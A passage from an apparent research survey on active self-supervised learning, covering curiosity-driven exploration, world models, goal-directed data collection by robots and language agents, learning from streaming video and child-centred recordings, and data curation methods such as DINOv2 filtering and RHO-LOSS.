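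In tests of the world models, each agent received a task only after it had finished exploring. It then labelled its stored data with the task's reward and learned a policy entirely from experience predicted by its world model. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, Plan2Explore performed almost as well as Dreamer, which had received the task's reward all along, and it did better on one task, making a one-legged robot hop.

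A world model is weakest in places the agent has never been, so the imagined sequences it produces there are the least reliable. Keller and colleagues measured a related problem when they trained policies for new tasks inside a world model that an agent had built by exploring. For a simulated walker seen through a camera, more practice in imagination always helped. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, it helped up to 50,000 training updates. At 500,000, the policy was no better at the start and learned much less from real play afterwards. They suggest that the model simulated familiar situations well but later stages of the game badly, so long practice specialised the policy to familiar situations.

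### Earlier loops that trained a vision system

Some of DySCOVER's predecessors put their vision systems through harder tests. Haber and colleagues' agent was a sphere with a camera in a simulated room ten metres square, and it could push or twist any visible object within two metres. Its world model took frames from before and after a movement and predicted the action between them. A second network, the self-model, predicted the world model's errors over the next several steps for any proposed action. The agent chose its actions at random, weighted towards those with high predicted errors. It could therefore rate a movement in advance without predicting the resulting images.

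At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's error fell. The error rose again when the agent found the objects. An object was then within its reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. When the self-model predicted forty steps ahead, the agent later gathered two objects and played with both, which it never did when the self-model predicted only five steps ahead.

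Haber and colleagues then tested the vision networks on tasks that were not used in training. For the agent that learned to identify its own actions, the network recognised which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% after random movement and about 6% for guessing. When the agents trained with two objects in the room, the first two figures rose to 39.7% and 16.1%. The world model also identified the force of a push correctly in 51% of cases instead of 42%. Random movement was a weak baseline because it hardly ever touched an object. One control agent had a curious policy, but its world model used a vision network with fixed random weights, and it still reached 22% on the shapes. The researchers had tested the visual layers of both the world model and the self-model and kept the best result, so much of the gain probably came from the self-model, which also trained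 on the curious agent's data.

Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, used no world model. Like Liu and Abbeel's, their vision network learned to match two altered copies of the same frame and to tell different frames apart. The policy's reward was the vision network's loss, so the policy was trained to raise the loss while the network was trained to lower it. The agent soon learned to raise it by standing still, because no network can tell identical frames apart and the loss is then as high as it can be. Du and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the mismatch between the two copies of a frame, which standing still does not increase.

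The agent spent 10 million steps walking and turning through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Du and colleagues then fixed the vision network's weights and trained a new policy on top of it to find a named type of object, such as a chair. They scored progress along an efficient route from 0 to 1:

| Where the vision network came from | Route score |
|---|---|
| Frames the curious agent collected | 0.119 |
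| Frames from an agent rewarded for visiting new places | 0.110 |
| Frames from random movement | 0.076 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 0.062 |
| No pretraining | 0.037 |

Even the best of these agents found its object only 4% of the time, with a standard error of about 2 points. The ranking reversed outside the simulator. A simple classifier that sorted real photographs of rooms into 59 types was right 21% of the time when built on the curious agent's network, compared with 55% for the ImageNet network. The curious agent had learned about the scanned buildings it explored, and 10 million frames from them could not replace a good collection of photographs.

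*SEAL* (Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) starts with an object detector already trained on labelled photographs and lets a simulated robot improve it without further labels. The robot builds a three-dimensional map of the rooms out of 5 cm cubes and records how confident the detector is about what each cube contains. The reward is the number of cubes for which this confidence exceeds 90%, so the robot seeks views that make the detector confident, whereas the other agents seek its errors. For example, it keeps viewing a couch from new angles until the detector recognises it from at least one of them. The system then stores that label in the map and projects it back onto every frame that showed the couch, including those in which the detector missed it. The detector trains on these corrected frames.

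On images from buildings that the robot had never visited, the standard detection score rose from 34.8 to 40.0. It reached 41.2 after the robot had explored each new building for 300 steps. A separate navigation system that used this detector found its target object in 62.7% of attempts, up from 54.4%. Chaplot and colleagues also swapped out each part of the method in turn. With random movement but the same labelling, the score was 35.4. With the best existing exploration method, it was 38.9, so the new reward added only about one point. Without the map-based labelling, the score never passed 35.7. The method can't correct the detector if it can't recognise an object from any angle, and it spreads the detector's confident mistakes to every frame that shows the object.

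### When the reward keeps changing

Reinforcement learning algorithms generally assume that the same action in the same situation keeps its value, but curiosity rewards are designed to change as the agent learns. If a robot arm receives a count bonus of 1/√n for its nth push of a cup, the hundredth push earns a tenth as much as the first, although the camera image may be identical both times. A policy that receives only the image can't distinguish the two pushes. The 2020 paper *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* points out that old bonuses also remain in the agent's estimates of future reward, so it may keep returning to places it has already learned.

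Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give the policy the missing information by adding the visit counts to its input. The same image and counts then always have the same reward, so the arm can learn a lasting rule, such as pushing whatever it has pushed least. The change improved exploration with several kinds of novelty score, in mazes and in three-dimensional environments. It works when a compact summary determines the score, as with counts, but when the score is the error of a large world model, the equivalent summary would be all of the model's weights.

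Another approach is to make the score change more slowly. The score changes because the world model improves, as intended, but also because the features it predicts shift as they train. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues removed the second cause by taking the features from a network with random weights that was never trained. This worked surprisingly well. Features trained to identify the agent's actions did better in only 55% of the Atari games, although they carried over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues also divided the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so that the policy did not have to adapt to a shrinking scale. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) computes its reward from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings that persists as the agent moves. The reward is the difference between what the reconstruction predicts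 for a new viewpoint and what the camera sees there. This gives the policy a steady signal, but it assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so an arm that pushes cups could not use it unchanged.

Some methods partly renew the reward. *Never Give Up*, one of the 24 objectives that Keller and colleagues compared, multiplies a long-term novelty bonus by a measure of how new a situation is within the current episode. In Craftax, an agent that had explored this way scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice on the game itself. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

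### Repetitive data and forgetting

Successive frames from one camera are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order forgets what it saw earlier. Du and colleagues call this constant domain shift, since the agent sees only one room or object at a time.

The remedy is easy in simulation, because many copies of the agent can run at once. Haber and colleagues ran 16 rooms and built each training batch from two random moments in each. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies and found that this made training much more stable. A laboratory with one physical arm has to rely on its replay buffer instead. In DySCOVER, a buffer of 16,000 frames, which holds only the last four cycles, raised the final error by 2% compared with a buffer of 200,000. That is encouraging, but the scene never changed and the arm was always in view. If an agent with the smaller buffer moved from a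 kitchen to a garage, the buffer would hold no frames of the kitchen after four cycles.

*ARROW* (Alyahya, 2026) divides the buffer into a short-term part for recent experience and a long-term part that preserves variety. On tasks with little in common, this led to much less forgetting than ordinary buffers of the same size did. But keeping all the data can be a mistake. If somebody replaces the table with a more slippery one, the old pushes teach the model the wrong friction. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes permanent changes from recurring ones, because discarding data by age works better when the old table is gone for good than when it will return.

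According to *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent that never clears its buffer retains nearly everything measurable about its old tasks in its world model, while its behaviour on those tasks decays. This is a serious fault in a robot that has to keep doing its old jobs, but a smaller one in active self-supervised learning, where the policy is supposed to abandon what the model has mastered and the model is the part worth keeping.

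### When the vision model and the policy change together

The policy chooses the observations that train the vision model, and it acts on the representations that model learns. In a simulated maze, *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* compared agents that explored with agents that went after known rewards. The explorers' networks developed a better-organised internal layout of the maze, while the reward-seekers saw too little of the maze to do the same. A policy that explores too little early on can therefore leave the vision model with a poor representation of the environment, which the next policy has to use.

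DySCOVER trains its networks in turns, so each network's target stays fixed while it trains, but the policy's inputs still change slightly each cycle. Du and colleagues found that training the policy and vision network together can also cause problems after exploration ends. When they let a new navigation policy's training update the vision network as well, noisy feedback from the task damaged what the network had learned, and the agent improved much more slowly. SEAL separates the stages further by finishing training the exploration policy before it retrains the detector.

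*ABot-World-0* (2026), a large world model, applies a similar separation to data collection in games and simulators. Its navigation agent heads for unexplored regions first, then searches nearby areas, and moves forward if neither is possible. Training feedback identifies where the world model is weak, and the collection system adjusts its strategy to gather more data of that kind, such as particular weather, traffic or times of day. This feedback changes only what the navigation agent is asked to collect. The drawback is delay, because each batch of data addresses weaknesses the model had before the batch began.

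## Data gathered in pursuit of goals

Most of the agents described so far acted to earn a reward for surprise, novelty or disagreement. In goal-directed self-supervised learning, the world model instead trains on the data a robot arm records while doing a task, such as putting cups on a shelf.

Data gathered in pursuit of a goal have several advantages. A robot arm with a goal, such as shelving cups, regularly reaches situations that random movements almost never produce. Its recordings mostly show the objects that people want it to handle, with few irrelevant details such as shadows or leaves. The goal also stays the same while the arm practises, so the policy has a steadier target than a curiosity reward.

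A robot arm that reliably shelves cups grips each one in the same place, so its data includes no examples of what happens when the grip is too low or the hand opens too early. A world model trained only on these successes may predict that every grip succeeds.

### Goals the robot sets itself

A robot rewarded for getting better at predicting the effects of its movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would be more useful to learn to push the ball in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, used this example against methods with such rewards, including some that Oudeyer had helped to develop. Their robot first picks an outcome and then looks for a movement that produces it, a strategy known as goal babbling. There are usually far fewer outcomes than movements. For their four-legged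 robot, 24 numbers define a movement, but three describe where the robot ends up and which way it faces. If each number can take ten values, there are 10²⁴ movements and only 1,000 outcomes.

The robot scores each attempt by its competence,

Γ = −‖y_g − y_f‖²

where y_g is the goal and y_f is where the attempt ended. If the miss is within a set tolerance, Γ is zero. Like Oudeyer and colleagues' earlier method, it tracks progress region by region, but the regions now divide the space of outcomes. The interest of a region depends on the last ζ attempts there:

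interest = | sum of Γ over the older half − sum of Γ over the newer half | / ζ

Suppose an arm is learning to reach points on a table, and ζ is 10. In one region its misses shrink from 3 cm in the older five attempts to 2 cm in the newer five. The sums are −45 and −20, so the interest is 2.5. In a region the arm can't reach, it stops 50 cm short every time, so the two sums are equal and the interest is zero. The interest is also zero where the arm already hits every goal. The robot therefore learns the limits of its reach without being given them in advance.

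Because the formula takes the absolute value, a region also becomes interesting when competence falls, for example after a joint breaks. However, chance differences between the two halves can't cancel out, so a region where the result is partly random always keeps some interest. With ten attempts, the interest due to chance averages about a quarter of the standard deviation of Γ.

In 70% of cases, the robot picks a region with a probability that rises with the region's interest and draws a random goal inside it. In 20%, it draws a goal from anywhere, and in the remaining 10% it tries a goal close to its worst failure in an interesting region. A movement that misses its goal is still useful, because it is a correct example of how to reach the spot where it ended.

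Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on an arm with many redundant joints, the four-legged robot, and an arm that controlled a flexible fishing rod. Exploring outcomes could be much faster than exploring movements, and choosing goals by progress in competence was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random. The robot practises a few good ways to reach each outcome and need not learn what all its other movements do, which Baranes and Oudeyer count as an advantage. But this can leave a predictive learner with poor predictions for any movement that the robot has no use for.

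The method also needs an engineer to describe outcomes with a few numbers. A robot with only a camera could use a picture as its goal and try to make the scene look like it, but nobody can list in advance all the pictures that a scene can produce. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, drew goals from pictures like those the robot had already seen and favoured the rare ones. They wanted to maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S in which the robot ends up:

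I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The first term is large when the goals are varied. The second is small when the robot's final state reveals which goal it was pursuing, as it does when the robot reaches its goals. An existing goal-reaching algorithm takes care of the second term, and Skew-Fit takes care of the first. A generative model q estimates how common each picture s is, and the picture receives the weight

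w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

If a door has been closed in 90% of the robot's pictures, ajar in 9% and wide open in 1%, then α = −1 makes each of the three a goal equally often. With α = −0.5, the shares are about 70%, 22% and 7%. The robot then practises reaching these goals, so it sees open doors more often. The generative model is retrained on the reweighted pictures, and the cycle repeats.

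Pong and colleagues proved that the goals eventually spread evenly over everything that can happen, given unlimited samples and some conditions on the policy. One condition is that the robot's final states must be at least as varied as its goals, which rules out a robot that ignores its goals and stays put. In simulations without Skew-Fit's reweighting, the goals had little variety. The door in the imagined goal pictures was always closed, and a puck that the robot should have pushed around was usually at its starting point. A real robot arm trained with Skew-Fit opened a door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, while the same algorithm without Skew-Fit began to open the door only after five hours.

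Skew-Fit is close to active self-supervised learning because nobody told the robot that the door mattered. However, the robot seeks rare pictures rather than ones that would improve a predictive model. Pong and colleagues measured how well the robot reached goals, so their results provide little evidence about prediction. A television showing static could also cause trouble, because each picture of static is rare and the robot cannot reproduce it when asked.

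### Tasks proposed by another model

A robot that draws goals from its own past has to come across an open door by accident before it can make opening one a goal. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used another model to suggest what to do. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, received a view of a table from the robot's cameras and wrote a short instruction, such as to put a carrot in a bowl. A pretrained policy called π0.5 then turned the instruction and the camera images into movements of a real arm. A video world model was trained on the recordings afterwards.

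Much of the variety came from a weakness in π0.5. It carries out familiar instructions well, but its behaviour varies widely when the instruction uses another verb or an odd description of the object, so Yin and colleagues told the vision-language model to vary its wording. Each episode also began with the objects where the previous one had left them. If an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the next instruction was to bring it back to the middle. With these resets and some limits on joint movement, the arm could run unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight.

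They collected 30 hours of this robot play with a carrot, a toy bear and a bowl, a pair of blocks, and a towel. People also operated the arm by remote control to record six hours of successful demonstrations and six hours of free play. They trained a copy of the same video model on each dataset, and each copy then predicted more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The table gives the prediction error as LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images are.

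| What happened in the clip | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slid | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slipped | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deformed | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

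Models trained on six hours of demonstrations or six hours of robot play predicted successes almost equally well. But training on robot play cut the error by 13% to 18% on missed grasps, slides, slips and collisions, which skilled operators avoid. When models trained on human recordings were wrong, they most often predicted a success that had not happened. The test somewhat favoured robot play, since nearly a quarter of the clips came from π0.5, the policy that had gathered the robot play data.

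The extra 24 hours cut the error on successes, where improvement was least needed, by a further 13%. They cut it by only 3% to 8% on missed grasps, slides, slips and deformations, and the error on collisions rose slightly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces redundant recordings.

Yin and colleagues also used the world models as stand-ins for the real robot. They ran 18 policies of varying skill 20 times each on the real arm and 50 times inside each world model. The success rates predicted by the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. The model trained on human play predicted worst, although it had beaten the one trained on demonstrations on five of the six kinds of clip. The researchers suggest that varied data can make predictions worse if the data don't resemble what the policies do.

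Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the world model to improve policies trained on ten or fewer demonstrations. On a real arm, success rates rose by up to 65%. The paper describes the baseline in one place as the original policy and in another as a policy improved inside the comparison world model. The experiment covered two tasks, removing a carrot from a bowl and folding a towel, with 20 real trials for each version of a policy. With so few trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Training for too long inside the world model made the policies worse in reality, because they learned to exploit its mistakes.

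Yin and colleagues agree that the ideal collector would choose whatever most reduces the world model's uncertainty, but they decided against it for practical reasons. Uncertainty estimates from a video model that keeps changing can make an unstable reward for a moving robot. The model would need frequent updates as data arrived, and the full version took two days to train on eight high-end processors. The reward would also drift, which makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. These are good reasons for a laboratory that wants to leave an arm running overnight. The results favour robot play over human recordings, but Yin and colleagues did not run an uncertainty-seeking arm for comparison, so it remains open whether robot play beats deliberate exploration.

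### Language agents that predict the results of their own actions

Language models increasingly work as agents that type commands, click on web pages and read the results. These results are often text, so the model can learn to predict them the same way it learned to predict other text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues addressed the problem of missing alternatives in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). At each step of a set of expert demonstrations, they also tried other actions in the environment and recorded the results. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the demonstrations contained 21,031 steps. Adding eight alternatives per step, drawn at random from the permitted actions, brought the total to 189,279 examples. Each agent first trained to predict the results of all these actions and then to imitate the experts. The demonstrations bring the agent to situations it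 might never reach alone, and the alternatives show the results of actions the experts didn't take. Many of the alternatives teach little. For example, the simulation returns "Nothing happens" when the agent examines a drawer while at a desk.

With the same total number of training updates, this beat plain imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks. The gain ranged from about one point on a question-answering benchmark to 18 points on a simulated web shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 42% to 60%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the largest model rose from 63% to 78%. In the web shop, training this way on an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation of the full set. Performance improved steadily with more alternatives per step. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the same alternatives only as examples of what not to do. That raised the largest model's score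 in the web shop from 47% to 53%, compared with 59% when it learned to predict the results, so the results themselves appear to carry useful information.

In ECHO, the data are purely a by-product. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning gets little from failures under such a reward, and their smaller model often failed more than 85% of the time. They therefore added a second term to the loss,

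L = L_task + λ · L_env

where L_env is the model's error in predicting the terminal's output after its own commands. The agent has to read that output anyway to choose its next command, so the extra term requires no new attempts and hardly any computation.

Each model made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.0, for a total of 445 attempts. Adding the prediction term to reinforcement learning raised the number of successful attempts from 12 to 23 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 23 to 48 for one with 14 billion. A third model, which had first imitated about 15,000 expert recordings, improved only from 34 to 35, perhaps because it had already learned from the recordings much of what models learn from the prediction term.

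Pursuing goals did not by itself produce a better world model. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well the models predicted terminal output in recordings of a stronger agent. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed their accuracy, even though the models solved more tasks. With the prediction term, the larger model's error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training. On two less familiar sets, it fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.23.

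The weight λ on the prediction term has to stay small. The term helped at 0.05, the paper's setting, but at 0.2 some runs collapsed into behaviour whose output was easy to predict and useless, like the arm that holds still to keep its error low.

The researchers also switched off the task reward and let their best 8-billion-parameter model continue learning from prediction alone. On new tasks of a familiar kind, its success rate rose by up to 3.8 points. On harder tasks, it issued so many malformed commands that it risked learning mainly what its own mistakes look like. After the researchers removed attempts with invalid commands, the success rate rose by 10 points on a set of Python tasks but fell by 3.9 on a set of broader system tasks. They suspect the results differed because Python's error messages identify the faulty command, while the broader tasks depend on files and processes that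 the output doesn't show.

### Whether the predictions cause the gains

An agent that trains to predict results and then solves more tasks may have improved for some other reason. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a model of 7 billion parameters. One version earned a reward when its prediction resembled the true result of an action. Another earned it for resembling a real result from a different, unrelated moment, and a third received a coin toss as its reward. The table shows the outcome in ALFWorld, where the agent either saw a list of permitted actions or had to compose its own:

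| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt, with list | Success in one attempt, without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Resembles the true result | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Resembles an unrelated result | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on wrong results kept about nine tenths of the gain, and training on a coin toss kept almost three quarters. Without the list, both did better than training on correct results. All the trained versions compared more candidate actions before choosing, and they spent 2% to 3% of their steps going in circles, compared with 25% before training. The training process seems to have encouraged these changes, whatever the reward.

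Che and colleagues used recordings that another model had made, and they did not test ECHO or Zhang and colleagues' method. Their objection applies less to ECHO, because both versions in each comparison had the same reinforcement learning and differed only in the prediction term. A control with mismatched results would still show how much of ECHO's gain depends on correct predictions.

Two other designs try to make prediction matter more for decisions. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent states what it understands and what it is unsure of, and these statements determine what it trains to predict. This consistently beat training on every next observation. It restores some of the purpose of active learning, although the agent chooses what to learn from its data rather than which data to collect. The agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*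 (2026) still uses prediction after training. It drafts an action, reads the predicted result and then revises the draft.

### When a by-product is enough

Suppose an arm that shelves cups drops one in a hundred, and its world model needs 200 drops to learn how cups fall. At 30 seconds per attempt, the arm has to shelve cups for 167 hours to see that many. If it drops them on purpose, it needs less than two hours. But if people will only use the model to plan ordinary shelving, the deliberate drops waste time, and recordings of ordinary work are better data.

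Data gathered as a by-product of pursuing a goal can match data sought on purpose when the situations that matter come up often during the work. They did in PlayWorld, partly because its policy was clumsy. It missed and dropped things often enough to teach the model about both, and a more skilled policy with the same instructions would miss and drop fewer. Varied goals, trying alternatives along the way, or adding an exploration bonus to the task reward can make up for some of that loss. An agent can also encounter new data as it improves, since a terminal agent that gets further into a task sees output it never saw before.

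The *Skew-Fit* experiments come closest to a direct comparison. Pong and colleagues tested their method against two that give a bonus for reaching rare states, and the robot that set its own goals did better at simulated door-opening, pushing and lifting. The test favoured Skew-Fit because it required reaching a pictured goal, which the robot had practised throughout, while an agent that seeks bonuses forgets how to return to places that no longer give any. A fair test for a predictive learner would give both kinds of collector the same hours on the same robot and compare the resulting world models on actions that neither had favoured.

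## Selecting from redundant and noisy streams

Yin and colleagues' robot arm could play unattended all night, but many of its recordings were redundant. Data from ordinary experience is usually worse. A robot filming a kitchen at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, but if somebody moves something once a minute, those frames show only about sixty different scenes. Long stretches show an empty room. When something happens, steam or a passing arm may hide it, and the microphone picks up the dishwasher along with the conversation.

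Dupoux and colleagues write that the primary limitation of learning from observation is that, without guidance or curation, a model may fail to learn anything useful from a noisy or uninformative stream. Curation means selecting, removing or reweighting data that have already been collected. An agent can instead act to get better data, for instance by turning its camera towards a person who is cooking. Filtering old recordings takes far fewer resources than moving a robot, so whether acting is worthwhile depends partly on how well filtering works.

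### Training on one long video

In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) trained vision models from scratch on a 12-hour video of a walk through London. They fed the models the frames in their original order, at just under four frames a second. Each training batch covered a few minutes of the walk, and each new batch replaced the oldest frame with the next one. Frames within a batch had an average similarity of 0.665, on a scale where unrelated photographs score about 0.

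They then trained each network further on labelled pictures, which is why even a network with no pretraining reached 71.9% on ImageNet:

| Pretraining on the London video | ImageNet accuracy | Street-scene segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 47.7 |
| Contrastive, frames in order | 68.7% | 52.0 |
| Masked patches, frames in order | 77.1% | 61.3 |
| Masked patches, frames shuffled | 77.0% | 63.5 |
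| Masked patches, frames in order, adapted method | 77.5% | 63.8 |

The contrastive method, the kind Du and colleagues used, trains a network to tell different frames apart. In a batch of near-duplicates, those frames may be two views of the same shopfront, and the method did worse on ImageNet than no pretraining. The masked method fills in hidden patches without comparing frames, so it was affected less. With a larger network, however, playing the video in order lowered the masked method's segmentation score from 67.8 to 58.2.

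The damage could come from the overlap between successive batches or from the similarity of the frames within each batch. To find out which, Martinović and colleagues shuffled ImageNet once and fed it through the same sliding window, which made successive batches almost identical but kept the pictures within each batch varied. Both this setup and ordinary training reached 77.4%, so the damage came from the near-duplicates within a batch.

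If the training signals from n examples all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent examples. With n = 512 and ρ = 0.665, that is about 1.5 independent examples. The real reduction is smaller because the method hides different patches in each frame, but a batch of 512 neighbouring frames still holds much less information than 512 photographs.

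The adapted method, StreamMAE, trains on a random quarter of each batch from the stream and varies the colours. Half the time, it also picks whichever of four possible crops of the frame has changed most since the previous frame. With the larger network, these changes raised the segmentation score from 58.2 to 69.0, slightly above the score for shuffled training on the same video.

New footage helped more than extra training on the old footage. Four passes over the original 12 hours raised the larger network's score from 69.0 to 71.7, while 50 hours of different walks raised it to 73.8. Sampling the same 12 hours four times as densely lowered the score to 65.2, even though the network made four times as many updates.

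Other researchers have changed the memory or the optimiser instead. *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) adds a small replay buffer of recent frames so the model can keep training while it waits for new ones. *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) keeps only the part of each update that differs in direction from earlier ones, and reports that this recovers the performance lost by training in order. When Martinović and colleagues applied this method to masked patches, it slightly improved the larger network but made the smaller one worse.

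The results also depend on where the test data come from. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023), standard training on a continuous stream did "not work at all". A specially adapted method matched standard training that used shuffled video one example at a time when both were tested on other videos, and beat it when the test used the stream the method was watching. The second test may matter more for a robot that stays in one kitchen. But the adapted method did best when it was trained on shuffled data, so learning in order still reduced performance.

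### Recordings made around children

Noise and clutter make it harder to learn from speech recordings. In *BabySLM*, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023) trained a speech model on 1,024 hours of adult speech recorded by microphones that children in 61 American families wore. When played pairs such as "hello" and "lello", the model gave the real word the higher probability 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It scored 50.3% on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

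The same model improved strongly on the word test when it trained on up to 1,024 hours of audiobooks, though it reached only 52.8% on grammar. Speech in the children's recordings was often distant, under-articulated or mixed with other sounds. The test also contributed to the gap, because it used clean synthetic voices that are more like audiobooks than home recordings. Lavechin and colleagues still consider the model's sensitivity to this difference a weakness, because infants have no trouble going from a noisy home to a quiet laboratory.

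Transcription can be seen as an extreme form of curation, since it removes everything except which sounds people made. On 128 hours of cleaner recordings of parents playing with children, the speech model scored 56.8% on words, while a model that read phonetic transcripts of the same recordings scored 75.4%.

A milder filter also helps. *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data* (2024) tested whether a prediction algorithm would become attuned to the sounds of the language it was trained on, as infants do with their native language. It did when trained on audiobooks, but not when trained on recordings made around children, unless the researchers limited its input to speech and made it insensitive to differences between speakers, pitches and rooms.

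Clean data are not always better, however. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes an earlier model, trained on 4,300 hours of recordings made around children under five, that did substantially better on child-speech tasks than models trained on adult speech. A filter that keeps only audio resembling audiobooks could therefore discard data that would help a model understand toddlers.

Pairing language with images adds a different kind of noise, because people often talk about things that are out of view. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tested whether sentences matched the images recorded at the same moment better than they matched random ones. Their score is 0 if real pairs look no different from shuffled pairs, and it can rise to 1. It was 0.916 for curated photographs with captions, 0.193 for instructional videos, and 0.012 for video from cameras on infants' heads. They trained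 models of two designs on roughly equal amounts of each kind of data. The models trained on captioned photographs approached the performance of CLIP, a widely used model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, while those trained on the infants' video performed near chance.

The infants aimed those cameras by moving their heads, so they had already partly selected the footage. But a head camera doesn't record where in the picture the child was looking. What the child chose to face also depended on what the child already knew, so a model that starts with no knowledge may need different footage.

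### What curation buys

Builders of large image models have developed filters for this problem. In *DINOv2*, the predecessor of DINOv3, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with about 1.2 billion web images and a group of smaller, curated datasets. They removed near-duplicates, including any web image that closely matched a test image. They then used an existing vision model to represent each image as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. For each image in the larger curated datasets, they typically took the four most similar web images. Four per image would have been too few for the small datasets, so they grouped the web images into clusters and sampled from those nearest to the curated images. This produced a training set of 142 million images in less than two days.

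They compared this set with 142 million images drawn at random from the same web pool:

| Test | Random web images | Curated web images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Species recognition (iNaturalist 2021) | 76.4% | 86.4% |
| Scene segmentation (ADE20K) | 48.5 | 47.7 |

The ten-point gain in species recognition is impressive because iNaturalist was not among the datasets that guided the selection. Curation did not improve scene segmentation, perhaps because ordinary web photographs already show many rooms and streets but few rare species.

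*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a data curation competition in which entrants used fixed training code and chose their data from 12.8 billion captioned images. The organisers' best entry kept 1.4 billion images that matched their captions and resembled those in ImageNet. A model trained on this set correctly classified 79.2% of ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size and training compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the filter favoured images similar to those in the test.

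*DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) compared balancing a pool of images by clustering with retrieving images similar to chosen datasets. On iNaturalist, the raw pool gave 70.1%, clustering 81.3%, retrieval 86.0%, and the full mixture 87.0%. Clustering therefore achieved about two thirds of the full mixture's gain over the raw pool without using information about the intended use. On ImageNet, the raw pool trailed the full mixture by only 2.4 points, 84.8% against 87.2%.

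Uncurated video has become more competitive. Martinović and colleagues' longest stream, 95 hours of city walks, contains about 1.3 million frames at their sampling rate, roughly as many as there are photographs in ImageNet. After training on this stream, their larger network did about as well on ImageNet and street scenes as it did after equally long training on ImageNet, though it did worse on ADE20K's more varied scenes. But these networks were much smaller than DINOv3, and the footage was partly selected, because the people who filmed the walks chose streets worth seeing.

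### Why a high loss is a poor guide

The filters described so far compare images with other images, and they mostly run once, before training. A learner could instead select data as it trains, using its own loss to find what it still predicts badly. But like a curiosity reward based on prediction error, this favors noise that the learner can never predict, such as static on a television.

Suppose a kitchen camera records 100,000 frames, and a glitch scrambles every pixel in 1,000 of them. If the learner keeps the 1% of frames with the highest loss, its training set may consist entirely of scrambled frames. A random selection of 1,000 frames would include only about ten scrambled ones.

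Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, proposed a different score, which they call RHO-LOSS:

score = loss of the current model − loss of a reference model

The reference model trains beforehand on a separate set of data, H, that resembles the situations in which people will use the current model. For four frames from the kitchen, the losses might be as follows:

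| Frame | Current model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty worktop, seen thousands of times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Page of a tax form, which the robot will never need to read | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Whisk, which the current model has hardly seen | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the learner selected by loss alone, it would train on the scrambled pixels first, then the tax form, and then the whisk. If it selects by the difference between its own loss and the reference model's, it trains on the whisk. The reference model's loss estimates the error that will remain after training, as the critic does in Bhaskara and Wang's curiosity reward. Subtracting this loss also lowers the score of things that the learner could master but nobody needs, because data from H would not help to predict them.

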